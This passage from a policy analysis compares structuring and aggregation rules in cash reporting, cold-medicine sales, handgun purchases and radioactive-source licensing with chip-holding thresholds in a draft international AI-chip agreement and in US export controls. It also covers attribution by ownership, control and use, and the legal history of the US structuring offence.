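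Nobody could have added the two purchases together. The national tracking system covers only categories 1 and 2, for which licensees must record each transfer by the end of the next business day. In 2009 the NRC's staff proposed to include category 3, but the commissioners split two to two and the proposal failed. The national licence database was also incomplete, because 30 of the 39 states that license such material themselves did not enter their smaller licences in it.

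A seller abroad provided the best evidence that a simple check can work. When GAO's investigators were ready to buy from it, the seller contacted the state authority about the licence, although US rules did not require this and it risked losing the sale. The state authority recognised the forgery and called the FBI, and GAO abandoned the purchase. But confirming that a licence is genuine doesn't establish that a purchase would keep the buyer within the licence's limit. For that, the regulator must know what the buyer already holds, and NRC officials had told GAO that licences were too complex for a fully automated check to be practical.

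The NRC agreed that sellers should verify category 3 licences with the regulator, but it wouldn't order them to do so immediately. It objected that GAO had considered the consequences of an attack without weighing its likelihood or the protections already in place. In measuring harm, the NRC looked at prompt deaths and immediate effects of radiation, while GAO included economic damage. GAO cited a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million.

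The NRC chose to write a new rule instead, but the commissioners later voted not to proceed with the draft. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, a 2024 report with the same main title, says that by June of that year nearly all work on the recommendations had stopped and the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 that GAO had made to it since 2012. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring central tracking of all category 3 material and licences. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed.

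The NRC may have been right about the risk and GAO too cautious. Either way, weaker checks below a threshold are safe only if small purchases are harmless even when combined. Chip regulators would have to decide whether that is true of chips before exempting small sales from verification.

### Handguns and the second dealer

A licensed US gun dealer must file a report when one buyer acquires two or more handguns at once or within five consecutive business days. The report alerts the authorities but doesn't stop the sale. The five-day window is longer than the single business day in the cash rule. If a customer buys one handgun on Monday and another on Thursday from the same dealer, the dealer must report both.

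If the customer buys the second handgun from a dealer across the street, neither dealer has to file this report, because each counts only its own sales. The customer could also avoid the report by waiting until the following Monday, which is the sixth business day. Extending the window would catch the later purchase, but catching a purchase from a second dealer would require a record that both dealers contribute to, like the one pharmacies have for cold medicine.

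### Shared records, identity checks and the cost of a nominee

Pharmacies in 11 states logged about 16 million boxes of cold medicine in a year, so the expense of recording sales can hardly be an obstacle for chips, which are far fewer and cost far more. The difficulty is getting every seller to take part. Cold medicine manufacturers pay for NPLEx, and each state requires its own pharmacies to use it. Chips have sellers in many countries, and a buyer refused in one could try another, as Oregonians did when they went to Washington for cold medicine. Chip sales records would therefore need to cover resale and exports.

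A pharmacist can check a customer's identity by comparing their face with a photograph, but chips usually go to companies, and a sham company can have genuine papers. GAO's investigators showed this in 2007 and 2016 by obtaining real licences for sham companies. Calling the regulator exposes a forged licence, but not a sham company that holds a genuine one. GAO has therefore suggested that the NRC consider visiting unknown applicants before they receive even small quantities. Visits would also be useful for chips, because a company with 90 data-centre chips should be able to show an inspector a building with enough power and cooling to run them.

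The cost of nominees depends on how much each can buy or hold. An organiser gains from using a nominee as long as

*c* < *h* × *v*

where *c* is the cost of the nominee, *h* is the number of units the nominee can take without attracting attention, and *v* is what each unit is worth to the organiser above its price. GAO found that smurfs bought boxes for $7 or less and that these sold for $30 to $100, so *v* was at least $23 and could reach about $93. The average box in 2011 held a little under 2 grams, and four such boxes fit within the monthly limit. Each nominee was thus worth roughly $90 to $370 a month. Out of that, the organiser had to pay the recruit and still make a profit, which may help explain why so many recruits were people with little money.

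Chips are worth much more, and a nominee could hold them indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $25,000 and a sham company costs $50,000 to set up and run. If each company can hold 90 chips, someone who wants 9,000 needs 100 companies, which add $5 million, or about 2 percent, to a $225 million purchase. Under the limit of 16 chips in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the same buyer needs 563 companies. These add about $28 million, or 12.5 percent, which a buyer who badly wanted the chips might still pay.

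Secrecy may be harder to maintain, because each company needs directors, premises and electricity, and any of its staff could talk. The Tennessee ring had at least eight members and dozens of false identities, and the police discovered it through a routine traffic stop. A government, though, would hardly need to pay for nominees, since it could place chips in ministries, universities and state-owned firms that already answer to it.

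## Adding up chip holdings: what to count and whose they are

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 16. To tell whether it is above that limit, a company with chips in several cities, some rented and some held through a joint venture, has to know how to convert different chips into one unit, which chips to add together, whose total they count toward, and when to count them. US export controls have had to settle the same questions for chips sold abroad, and in places they do it better than the draft.

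### Speed and memory

The draft requires governments to declare and monitor every "covered chip cluster", which it defines as chips with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". A cluster that exceeds either limit is covered. Accelerator memory is the fast memory that comes with an AI chip, and 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of it.

The draft measures computing capacity by total processing performance (TPP), a score that also appears in US export law. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Performing twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long gives the same TPP.

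Suppose a site has *n*₁ chips of one type, *n*₂ of another and so on, and a chip of each type has a TPP of *P* and a memory of *m* gigabytes. The two sums are

*C* = (*n*₁*P*₁ + *n*₂*P*₂ + …) / 15,824

*M* = *n*₁*m*₁ + *n*₂*m*₂ + …

and the site is above the threshold if *C* > 16 or *M* > 1,280. Eight H100s and four newer chips, each with twice an H100's TPP and 192 GB of memory, give *C* = 8 + 8 = 16, which is exactly at the limit and therefore allowed. But *M* = 640 + 768 = 1,408, so the site is over on memory.

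The original draft limited only computing capacity. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026), written by a colleague of the drafters at MIRI, explains that this left too much room for someone to spread a secret training run over many small sites. If memory also counts toward the limit, fewer chips fit under it at each site, and MIRI estimates that the evader would need five times as many sites and pay nearly twice as much. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates to scales nobody has tried, so it is more reliable on whether these numbers would rise than on how much.

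A buyer can also split computing power by ordering several weaker chips in place of one powerful chip it cannot get. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, left this option open when it set its first limits on AI chips in 2022. In 2023 BIS added a test of performance density, roughly a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. The strictest category, as restated in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

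A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If the maker divides the design into three, each part has a TPP of 1,600 and a third of the area. The density is still 6, so every part stays in the strictest category. If the maker divides it into four, each part has a TPP of 1,200, which is too low for the density test to apply. A ratio is a good defence against splitting because division doesn't change it, but BIS still needed a minimum size to exempt ordinary small chips, and any part below that minimum is exempt too. It is hard to think of a similar ratio for a company's holdings, since the chips are the same whether a site has 15 of them or 15,000.

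### Chips that work together

Under the draft, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A hundred small sites that share one training run therefore already count as a single covered cluster, whoever owns them.

An inspector can count the chips in a room and test its connections, but can learn little from one room about whether its chips have been working with others elsewhere. MIRI points out that an evader whose site was discovered could deny doing anything prohibited. Fifteen H100s on an ordinary internet line are lawful, and plenty of innocent firms could have the same setup. The authority would need evidence from a second site, or from someone who worked on the network.

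The wording is also unclear about unconnected chips. It covers "any set of AI chips", which, read literally, includes any 17 H100s anywhere in the world. The notes by Scher and colleagues show that they mean interconnected chips. But then a company with 1,500 H100s in 100 unconnected rooms has no covered cluster to declare, and it could connect them the following week.

US export law has had a comparable rule since 19 November 2026. An exporter of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP, about 758 H100-equivalents, to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

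The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition looks narrower than the draft's wording, since two sites might work on one job without replicating each other's data. It also gives operators a reason to avoid linking their sites, and Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to the affected customers.

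As the firm describes it, chips are totalled for each data centre, not each customer. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100-equivalents from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000 without any operator reaching the threshold. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the firm lists the threshold and the aggregation method among the issues to raise.

A chip rule should probably keep the test of connection, because it covers unrelated owners who pool their chips. But it also needs a test that works when nobody can prove a connection. Ownership is the obvious candidate, since invoices and share registers exist however the chips are used.

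### Whose chips they are

The simplest attribution rule assigns chips to whoever has legal title, and in most cases an invoice shows who that is. But a parent company can put each room of chips in a separate subsidiary, and a financing deal can transfer title to a bank that never takes possession of them. In either case, the parent would have nothing to declare under this rule.

A majority-control rule assigns a parent all the chips of every company in which it holds more than half the votes, including companies it controls through other companies. This comes closer to reflecting who can give orders, but the count changes abruptly at one half. A parent that reduces its share of the votes from 60 to 50 percent no longer counts any of the company's chips, though it may still run the business. In a joint venture with two equal partners, neither has a majority, so neither counts the chips. A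 threshold of "half or more" would make both partners count them.

In September 2025, BIS published a rule that extends the restrictions on listed foreign companies to affiliates that they own by half or more. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China. Attribution by ownership affects many companies at once, so governments can easily end up bargaining over it.

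Under a proportional rule, a parent with 40 percent of a company counts 40 percent of its chips. Selling a few shares changes the parent's total only slightly, and if every owner declares its share, the declarations add up to the right number of chips. But the rule can badly undercount the chips a parent controls through a chain of companies. If a parent owns 51 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of another, which owns 51 percent of a third, the parent controls all three. A majority-control rule would count all the chips at the bottom of the chain, while a proportional rule counts only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 percent, of them.

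A rule based on use assigns chips to whoever runs work on them, and it is the only one of these rules to cover a company that rents all its chips. Leased chips are fairly easy to count, because the contract sets out how many the customer has and for how long. On a cloud service, one chip may serve several customers in an hour, so the rule has to specify whether to count a customer's reserved capacity, peak use, or average use. Averaging over a year would be a mistake, since a customer that used 12,000 chips for one month and none for the rest of the year would report only 1,000. Reserved capacity is the easiest to check, and peak use would cover customers who reserve nothing.

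The 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, combined several of these approaches. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small buyers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it. The rule's counting method is still useful, partly because BIS had a particular evasion in mind. Press reports had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) says officials also worried about shell companies and remote access through cloud services.

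The rule gave each small buyer an annual allowance. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* defines the buyer as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" of the chips, so all of a group's subsidiaries shared one allowance. FinCEN, by contrast, presumes that companies with a common owner are separate. Large cloud companies from allied countries could put no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one country outside the list of allies, and their computing power was also counted across the whole group, including parents and subsidiaries.

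BIS recognised that one company might own the chips in a data centre while another operated them. The owner had to apply for the approval that allowed large purchases, and a separate operator needed approval too. A chip registry could likewise require declarations from both. Counting some chips twice would not matter when the authority compares each holder with a threshold, but it would inflate a national total. The authority could use serial numbers to avoid this. Scher and colleagues already want the register to include them, where available, along with each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and connections.

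### One hundred sites under one parent

Suppose a parent company has shares in 100 companies, each with one site and 15 H100s. Each site has 15 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and 1,200 GB of memory, which puts it below both limits. The companies have 1,500 chips in total, and the table shows how many the parent would count under two attribution rules.

| Companies | Chips | Parent's share | Majority control | Proportional |
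| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 300 | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| 30 | 450 | 60% | 450 | 270 |
| 30 | 450 | 40% | 0 | 180 |
| 20 | 300 | 25% | 0 | 75 |
| **100** | **1,500** | | **750** | **825** |

A per-site rule gives a declared total of zero. An aggregate threshold based on legal title also gives zero, because each company owns only 15 chips. The majority-control rule gives 750 chips, and the proportional rule gives 825. If the parent's engineers run work at all 100 sites, a rule based on use gives 1,500.

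The two middle totals are close only by coincidence. If the parent reduces its 60 percent shares to 50 percent, the majority-control total falls from 750 to 300, while the proportional total falls from 825 to 780. If it instead raises its 40 percent shares to 51 percent, the majority-control total rises to 1,200, while the proportional total rises only to 874.5.

Another owner may or may not count the chips that the parent doesn't. If another company owns the remaining 60 percent of the third group, it counts those 450 chips under the majority-control rule. If three investors own 20 percent each, nobody counts them.

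An authority could combine the rules by counting chips in full wherever the parent has control or use, and in proportion to its share otherwise. Leaving use aside, the total in the example is then 750 + 180 + 75 = 1,005. Combining the rules fixes a weakness in each, because a chain of 51 percent shares no longer shrinks the total and a parent that drops to 50 percent still has to count half. It also means more paperwork and some double counting. An authority that wanted only one rule should choose control, defined to include contracts and board appointments as well as votes, because the purpose of a chip threshold is to identify who can use the chips.

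### A date for holdings, a window for purchases

A declaration of holdings needs a counting date. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would have each government submit its register within 120 days of the agreement's start and update it at least every 90 days. A holder that knows the date can lend or move chips just before it and take them back just after. The draft therefore forbids rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, and it requires 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer of AI chips. A simpler safeguard would be to have holders declare the largest number of chips they held at any time since the previous declaration.

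A limit on purchases has to cover a set period, and the AI Diffusion Rule used the calendar year. Each small buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, from all exporters and through any number of intermediaries. A buyer could therefore get 3,400 within a few weeks by taking half in December and half in January. A rolling 12-month window would have prevented that, but a buyer could still have accumulated 5,100 chips over three years. For larger foreign data-centre companies with approval, BIS instead capped the number of chips each could have installed in a country, at about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. Chips that a company lost or resold no longer counted towards its cap.

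BIS also relied on buyers to add up their own purchases. Before a shipment, the buyer had to certify that it had not yet received its full allowance that year, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days. The certificate described the goods but did not have to state the quantity. Exporters had to give BIS advance notice only of shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 202 H100s. Nine shipments of 200 H100s would have exceeded the annual allowance without requiring notice, so BIS could not have caught a buyer who lied from these papers alone. A registry that recorded the quantity in every sale, as pharmacies do for cold medicine, would not depend on the buyer's word.

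An older export rule does more to prevent deliberate splitting. It lets exporters send low-value goods to many countries without a licence, up to a dollar limit for each type of good. Under the current text from BIS, exporters may not present one large order as two small ones, and neither they nor their customers may "structure or adjust orders" to stay within the limit. An order that really is within the limit may be sent in several shipments, for example if the exporter runs out of stock partway through.

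The same rule has an annual ceiling for each customer of 12 times the order limit, or $60,000 if the limit is $5,000. A customer who divides a $9,000 order into two of $4,500 to get under the limit breaks the ban on splitting but stays far below the ceiling. A customer who buys $70,000 worth in a year exceeds the ceiling, even if nobody can prove why the orders were small. The goods must also be valued at the selling price or the market price, whichever is higher, so a cooperative seller can't bring a large order under the limit by undercharging. In 2025 BIS stopped allowing the exception for advanced chips, because exporters could have used it to avoid the quantity limits in the AI Diffusion Rule.

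### What a floor leaves out

Every threshold exempts holdings up to some floor. If the floor is *f* and there are *n* nominal holders, each can have *f* without declaring anything, and the uncounted total *U* can reach

*U* = *n* × *f*

With a floor of 16 chips, up to 1,600 chips can stay uncounted across 100 companies if the authority can't link any of them. Attribution reduces the number of holders that count separately. If the authority can sort the companies into *g* groups, each with its own controlling owner, at most *g* × *f* chips can stay uncounted, which is 80 chips for five groups. Spending money to find out who owns the companies may therefore reduce *U* more than lowering the floor would.

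A floor on purchases also lets the uncounted total grow each year. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, ten buyers with no common parent could each have received 1,700 H100s a year for three years, or 51,000 in all. The law firm Clifford Chance's summary, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), notes that these small orders did not count against the country caps of about 50,000 chips. Ten small buyers in one country could therefore have roughly doubled the number of chips it received under its cap. BIS accepted this because it judged, correctly, that one buyer's allowance was well below what training a leading model requires, but the combined allowances of ten buyers acting together might not be.

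BIS considered a similar floor in 2026. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which relies on press reports of a leaked draft, the lightest review would have applied to purchases of fewer than 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips or the equivalent. Larger purchases would probably have needed government approval before the buyer could seek a licence. If a single entity bought more than 200,000 chips, its government would have had to give security assurances, and the entity would have had to invest in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the first reports, amid falling chip shares and disagreement within the White House.

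Tiers like these give buyers a reason to split their orders at each boundary. A company that wants 3,000 GB300s could avoid a government review by placing four orders through four affiliates, unless the rule added up the group's purchases. It would have even more to gain at 200,000, where splitting could let it avoid a large investment. The cost of a nominee matters most just above a boundary, where a buyer needs only a few extra companies to stay below it.

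### Universities, small firms and a room of gaming PCs

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly to avoid regulating individuals. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few people own so many. The number also fits the draft's limits on training. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to reach the amount of training that requires approval and about two years to reach the prohibited amount.

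Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to come down, for example to 8. They did not set it lower from the start partly because smaller sites are harder to find. They consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They also discuss starting with the largest sites and lowering the limit in stages, though that would give states more time to hide chips.

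Hobbyists with one or two chips would have nothing to declare. The draft asks governments only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and it doesn't require registration of loose chips. But suppose a gaming card has a third of an H100's TPP. A university teaching lab or gaming café with 50 such cards in one room has 16.7 H100-equivalents, which makes it a covered cluster if the cards count as AI chips. The draft's definition includes graphics processors and leaves the details to an annex. In export control, the AI Diffusion Rule dealt with such hardware through a separate exception for retail purchases such as gaming systems, according to *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA.

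Universities are a harder case. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three servers in one building with eight H100s each, and a computer science department could easily own that many. The department would have to keep them in a declared facility, accept monitoring and get approval before moving a chip. It might also have to send its servers to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider that very onerous, since cloud customers already work this way, but it would be a serious obstacle for a group that studies the hardware itself.

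Adding up chips by owner makes the problem larger. A university is one legal person, so five laboratories with four H100s each put it above the threshold of 16, even if they have never shared a machine. Probably nobody at the university knows the total. A small firm's chips are easier to count, but it has fewer people to do the paperwork.

The size of the exemption matters less to small buyers if it comes with conditions. Clifford Chance reports that most chip orders fell within the AI Diffusion Rule's small-buyer allowance, so most buyers would have avoided a licence, though not the certificate. Fudan University argues, partly guessing from existing BIS guidance, that small buyers under the withdrawn draft would still have faced strict checks, including proof that they were in business before October 2022. Requiring that proof would stop someone from setting up sham companies to use the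 exemption, but it would also exclude every genuine company founded since then.

One remedy is to separate the duty to declare chips from the duty to have them monitored. Connected clusters above 16 H100-equivalents could remain subject to the draft's full duties, while a group with unconnected chips would only file a short annual declaration if its total exceeded a higher threshold, such as 100 H100-equivalents. The university with 20 scattered H100s would file nothing. The parent in the worked example would have to declare its 1,500 chips, or however many the attribution rule assigned to it, even if its sites had never exchanged data with each other.

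The higher floor also helps evaders, who could put up to 100 unconnected chips in each nominee's name. Hiding 9,000 chips would take 90 nominees instead of 563, so the authority would have to weigh the time it saved universities against making chips much easier to hide.

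## The crime of structuring and how purpose is proved

The aggregation rule sets out which transactions banks must add together, but it places no duty on their customers. Congress had allowed Treasury to require a report from anyone who took part in a large cash transaction, but Treasury required one only from the financial institution, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Before 1986, a customer who split a deposit so that the bank filed no report therefore broke no reporting rule, and usually the bank didn't either.

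### Guilty in New York, innocent in Boston

Prosecutors fell back on two general laws. One makes it a crime to conceal a material fact from a federal agency by a "trick, scheme, or device". The other punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime.

This worked in *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983). The defendant had turned about $185,200 in cash into about 21 cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000, under several names, some of them false. He argued that he could not have concealed anything, because he had no duty to report his transactions. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, held that it was enough that he knew about the reporting rule and had arranged his purchases to stop the banks from filing.

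It failed two years later in the First Circuit's *United States v. Anzalone* (1985). On 13 November 1980 the customer bought three cheques totalling more than $25,000 from a Boston bank. By 1 December he had bought nine more, for $75,000, and none of the 12 exceeded $10,000. The court reversed his conviction and dismissed the indictment because, as *United States v. Maroun* (1990) summarises the decision, the reporting law imposed no legal duty on him.

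Other courts divided in the same way. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice lists the appeals courts in New York and Denver as favoring conviction and those in Chicago, St. Louis and San Francisco as opposing it. Even the Eleventh Circuit refused to convict in a later case. By then, people who hurried from bank to bank with other people's cash were common enough to be nicknamed "smurfs", after the cartoon characters.

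### What section 5324 forbids

Congress made structuring a separate offence in October 1986, with effect from the following January. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone, for the purpose of evading a cash report, to cause a bank not to file one, cause a bank to file a false one, or structure a transaction. Attempting to structure, or helping someone else to do so, is also an offence. According to a Senate committee report, the new section would adopt the reasoning of *Tobon-Builes* and undo *Anzalone*.

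The statute doesn't define "structure", but Treasury's regulations do. A person structures by conducting cash transactions, alone or with others, "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days", in order to evade the reporting requirement. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, notes that the sums need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

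The offence therefore covers transactions that the aggregation rule does not add together because they involve different days, banks or people. If three people move $600,000 through four banks in five days without triggering a report, and do so to avoid reports, all three are guilty. The banks' own duty does not change. Under FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)*, a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days to prevent a report is structuring, even though the bank has no total to report.

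In *United States v. Paul* (1994), the Eleventh Circuit said that whether a bank had to file a report for any particular withdrawal was "wholly irrelevant" to Paul's guilt. Paul had a cashier's cheque for $74,500 and knew that cashing it would produce a report. He exchanged it for eight smaller cheques to withdraw the money over several days.

A person can structure even without having $10,000 on hand. Suppose someone holds cheques worth $9,000 and expects more than $1,000 in further cheques tomorrow. If he cashes the $9,000 today to keep the total from being reported, prosecutors may charge him with one count of structuring. The same court gave this example in a later case, *United States v. Sperrazza*, which Linn (2016) discusses.

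In the Senate report's examples, a customer who converts $18,000 into two cheques of $9,000 so that no bank will report it commits the offence, but one who splits $2,000 into four parts of $500 does not, because nobody would have had to report $2,000. Since 2001 the section has also covered special reporting orders for particular areas, so a customer who splits $2,000 in this way to avoid a $1,000 order near the Mexican border would be guilty.

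The section does not require the money to come from crime. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a man convicted over two transactions on a single day, although prosecutors never claimed that his cash had a criminal source. The law punishes keeping information from the government, which a person can do with wages, savings or an inheritance.

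The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to ten, and the maximum fine doubles, if the person structures while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The government can also take the structured money, even if its owner earned it lawfully.

### Eight cheques for a gambling debt

The offence soon raised the question of whether a person could commit it without knowing it existed. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back on the due date with $100,000 in cash and said he wanted no written report of the payment. An official told him the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque for the whole debt without reporting anything. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to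 local banks.

The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to report large cash transactions too. He and his wife then bought $9,500 cheques, each from a different bank. At some banks they asked for two cheques, but cancelled when they learned that this would mean a report. Ratzlaf returned to the casino with eight cheques totalling $76,000. A few weeks later he gave cash to three other people to buy more cheques.

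At Ratzlaf's trial, the judge told the jury that the government had to prove he knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but did not have to prove he knew that structuring was itself illegal. The jury convicted him, and the appeals court in San Francisco upheld the conviction.

In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion depended on the meaning of "willfully". The structuring section had no penalty of its own at the time and relied on a general provision that punished anyone "willfully violating" the reporting laws. The section already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that. Courts had also read the word to require a purpose to disobey the law when they applied it to neighbouring offences. Ginsburg concluded that Ratzlaf could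 be convicted only if he had known that what he was doing was illegal.

The government replied that nobody structures innocently, so the act itself proves a bad purpose. Ginsburg answered that a small trader might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to lower her risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide his wealth from a former wife. US law also often lets people arrange their affairs around a threshold. In 1873 the Court had approved of a man paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more.

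Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the four dissenters. He argued that "willfully" in criminal law normally means that a person knows what he is doing, and that the purpose requirement already protects people who split their cash for ordinary reasons. In his view, anyone who sets out to evade a report must know that the government regulates cash, so he can't complain that he had no warning. Blackmun also rejected the comparison with tax. Thresholds are part of how a tax system works, and people can use them without defeating it, but someone who evades a cash report deprives the government of the information the rule exists to collect. He expected the decision to make most prosecutions difficult or impossible.

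Ginsburg thought this was exaggerated, since a jury can infer what a defendant knew from what he did. But in the short run, Blackmun was closer to the truth. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had never looked for evidence that the defendants knew the law. The ruling also applied to finished cases, and people already convicted began filing large numbers of petitions.

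Congress overturned the ruling eight months later. An amendment that took effect on 23 September 1994 gave the structuring section its own penalty provision, without the word "willfully".

Blackmun seems to have understood better what Congress wanted, but Ginsburg's worry about fairness still applies after the amendment. Many people have heard that banks report large deposits, but far fewer know that it is a crime to make smaller ones to avoid the report. Treasury had noticed this problem before the case arose. In 1988 it proposed requiring banks to tell their customers about the offence, but it withdrew the proposal a year later.

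### What a prosecutor has to prove now

Since the amendment, the prosecutor only has to prove that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirement, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *2034. Sample Instruction* confirms. In practice, this means proving three facts. The defendant carried out, arranged, assisted or attempted a cash transaction. He knew that banks report cash above a certain amount, because he could not intend to evade a report he did not know about. And he chose the amounts, days, places or people to prevent that report. The prosecutor does not have to show that he knew structuring was a crime, that he owed tax, or that he had anything else to hide.

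Proof that a defendant knew the reporting rule often comes from whoever warned them about it. In Ratzlaf's case, it came from the casino official and the bank clerks. In an older case about carrying cash across the border, a court accepted official notices on display as evidence that a traveller knew the rule.

Purpose is harder, because prosecutors usually have to infer it from behaviour. A single deposit of $9,500 says almost nothing about why the customer chose that amount. A series can say a good deal, and some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose a shop takes more than $10,000 on a proportion *p* of its days, and the owner banks each day's takings in full. The chance that *n* deposits in a row all stay at or below $10,000 is

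(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

if one day's trade doesn't affect the next. With *p* at one in four, the chance for 20 deposits is about 0.3 percent. That is low enough to make an investigator suspicious, but among 10,000 honest shops of this kind about 32 would show the same run by luck. For a shop that never takes more than $9,000 in a day, *p* is zero and the run means nothing at all. Bank records alone don't reveal *p*, so investigators need the shop's own accounts or some other evidence.

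The customer's actions can be evidence of purpose. The man in FinCEN's account used several branches over a period of weeks, for amounts between $5,000 and nearly $10,000. On one day during that period, he deposited cash at a branch but withheld some of it. Ratzlaf's cancelled purchases were similar. If a customer asks for two cheques but drops one when he hears the word "report", that is strong evidence that he wants to avoid the report. Driving past three branches to reach a fourth also suggests that purpose, though the drive could have an innocent reason.

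Money orders can show the same thing when the splitting happened before the money reached the bank. The FFIEC tells examiners to look for consecutively numbered money orders in groups that total less than $10,000, or for money orders that share the same handwriting or small mark. One person probably bought them all, even if several people deposit them.

Defendants' own statements can also prove purpose. In 1986 Justice Department officials told the Senate that the defendants in *Anzalone* and two similar cases had made statements that would have proved their purpose under the new section. An Australian business owner tried to deposit more than A$1 million in cash, and when bank staff asked where it came from, he said he had stockpiled it to avoid paying tax. The bank's report of this visit started the investigation, according to *Offender structures $2.5 million over five years to evade tax*,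 published by AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering regulator.

### Which explanations work

FFIEC's manual also says that examiners should not assume a customer is structuring just because they deposit $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. It says the bank should first look at the customer's history and the nature of the business.

A useful test is whether the customer would have split the money if banks never reported anything. The shopkeeper who banks her $9,000 takings each evening would have done the same. So would a trader whose insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises, and who goes to the bank whenever he gets close to that limit. Neither is evading a report, even if both know that the rule exists. A customer who knows nothing about the rule also has a defence, because he can't have split the money to avoid a report.

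The people in Ginsburg's sympathetic examples fail this test. The trader who fears an audit, the saver who fears burglars and the man hiding money from his former wife all split their cash to avoid the report, whatever their reasons for avoiding it. Their ignorance of the law might have protected them in 1994, but today they can only hope for leniency from a jury or prosecutor. During the argument in *Ratzlaf*, the government's lawyer accepted that the trader could be prosecuted unless she had a special exemption. Blackmun doubted this because he thought that legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits would protect her, but she kept each deposit small to avoid the report.

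In an earlier case, from 1992, the appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for the depositor, refusing to let the government forfeit his money without a trial. He had received a large cash gift from an eccentric old woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house, and he deposited it in several steps. The court held that a jury might believe he did so to protect the woman's privacy and keep burglars away. It is unclear how much this ruling would help a defendant now, but at the least it shows that a jury's view of the person can matter as much as the pattern of deposits.

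### Australia asks what it is reasonable to conclude

Australia requires reports of cash transactions of A$10,000 or more, and its offence starts from the pattern instead of the person's state of mind. The text is in section 142 of AUSTRAC's *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006* (2024). The prosecution must first show that the defendant was a party to at least two transactions too small to report, or caused someone else to be. The court then considers how the defendant carried them out, including

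- the value of each transaction and their total value
- the period they covered and the intervals between them
- the places where they happened

along with any explanation the defendant has given. The defendant is guilty if "it would be reasonable to conclude" that avoiding a report was the sole or dominant purpose. He can still escape by proving that it was not, but the burden of proof is then on him. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of 300 penalty units (a standard unit whose dollar value changes from time to time), or both.

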